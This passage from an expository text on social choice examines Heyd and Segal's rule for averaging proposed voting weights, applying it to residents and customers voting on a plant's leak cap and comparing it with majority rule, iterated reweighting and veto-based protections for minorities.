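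1. The result depends only on which weights people propose for each group, and not on who proposes them.
2. If everyone multiplies the weight they propose for a group by the same factor, the group's final weight changes by that factor.

The first condition already makes the members equal, because swapping a resident's proposal with a customer's cannot change the result. Someone who thinks that experts or people at risk should have more say over the weights would reject that condition. The theorem therefore gives a reason to use the average once people have an equal say in the first round, but it cannot justify that equal say, which has to rest on arguments about persons, such as their equal worth or fairness between people who disagree.

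Heyd and Segal also require every proposal to distribute the same total weight. In the earlier example, where 20 residents asked to count ten times as much as the 80 customers, fixing a customer's weight at 1 gave a Nash cap of 0.417. If every proposal distributes the same total instead, the cap is 0.535. The requirement limits what people can gain from extreme proposals, since residents who asked for a thousand times a customer's weight would still each distribute the same total as everyone else.

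### Can a majority strip a minority of weight?

Heyd and Segal allow weights of zero, so a majority could try to exclude a minority altogether. The table shows the residents' combined share of the weight, as a percentage, when the average rule is applied to the same 20 residents and 80 customers. With only two groups, the theorem doesn't require the average, but a developer could still use it.

| Share residents propose for themselves | Share customers propose for residents | Residents' final share | Nash cap |
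|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 0.667 |
| 100% | 0% | 20% | 0.667 |
| 20% | 0% | 4% | 0.923 |
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 0.471 |

Averaging the weights protects residents better than a majority vote on them would. Each person controls one hundredth of the total weight, so residents can always secure 20% by assigning all of theirs to themselves. Under majority rule, customers could reduce the residents' share to zero and set the cap at the legal maximum.

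However, residents lose most of this protection if they propose equal weight for everyone while customers do not. Each resident then counts only a sixth as much as each customer. If residents expect this, they have reason to claim all the weight too, and the vote then gives every person equal weight, which it could have done from the start. Open conflict over a leak cap is a harsher test than the moral disputes Heyd and Segal had in mind.

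In their own example, the rule helps a minority. One fifth of the population supports a measure and the rest oppose it. The supporters and a quarter of the opponents, together 40% of the population, want only the supporters' votes to count. The other 60% would give each supporter a weight of 2.4 and each opponent 0.65. Averaging everyone's proposals gives each supporter a weight of 3.44 and each opponent 0.39, so the measure passes with 69% of the weighted vote. Under the weights that the 60% proposed, it would have narrowly failed, with 48%. Extreme proposals from a minority of voters can therefore change the outcome, even when every proposal distributes the same total weight.

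There is good reason to stop after one round of equal votes. Recounting the same proposals with the new weights until the weights stop changing, to try to escape the regress, would favor whichever group is less willing to share. If customers propose zero for residents and residents propose equal weight, residents lose their protection, as their share falls from 4% to 0.8% in the next round and then towards zero. If residents claim everything and customers propose equality, residents eventually get all the weight, although they are only a fifth of the population.

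A developer could also protect minorities by limiting what the vote can decide. Dong and colleagues measure a group's veto power by the largest fraction of the options it can exclude no matter what everyone else reports. They cite the economist Hervé Moulin's proof that if a group's veto power exceeds its share of the voters, there is a risk that no option remains. Suppose the options are every share of the weight that residents could get, from 0% to 100%, and each group disapproves of the options it wants to block. Residents can then exclude every share below 20%, and customers every share above it. This leaves only 20%, which again gives each person equal weight.

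If the groups instead use their vetoes directly on the leak cap, residents can exclude the loosest fifth of the range and customers the tightest four fifths, which leaves a cap of 0.8. Equal weights under the Nash rule would give 0.667. The same principle of protection leads to different specifications depending on what people vote on, and someone must choose what they vote on before the voting starts. Heyd and Segal leave open whether some matters, such as human rights, should ever go to a vote. For the plant, the developer could set a minimum weight for every affected person, or a legal limit on the risk to any resident, and let people vote only on departures that respect that minimum or limit.
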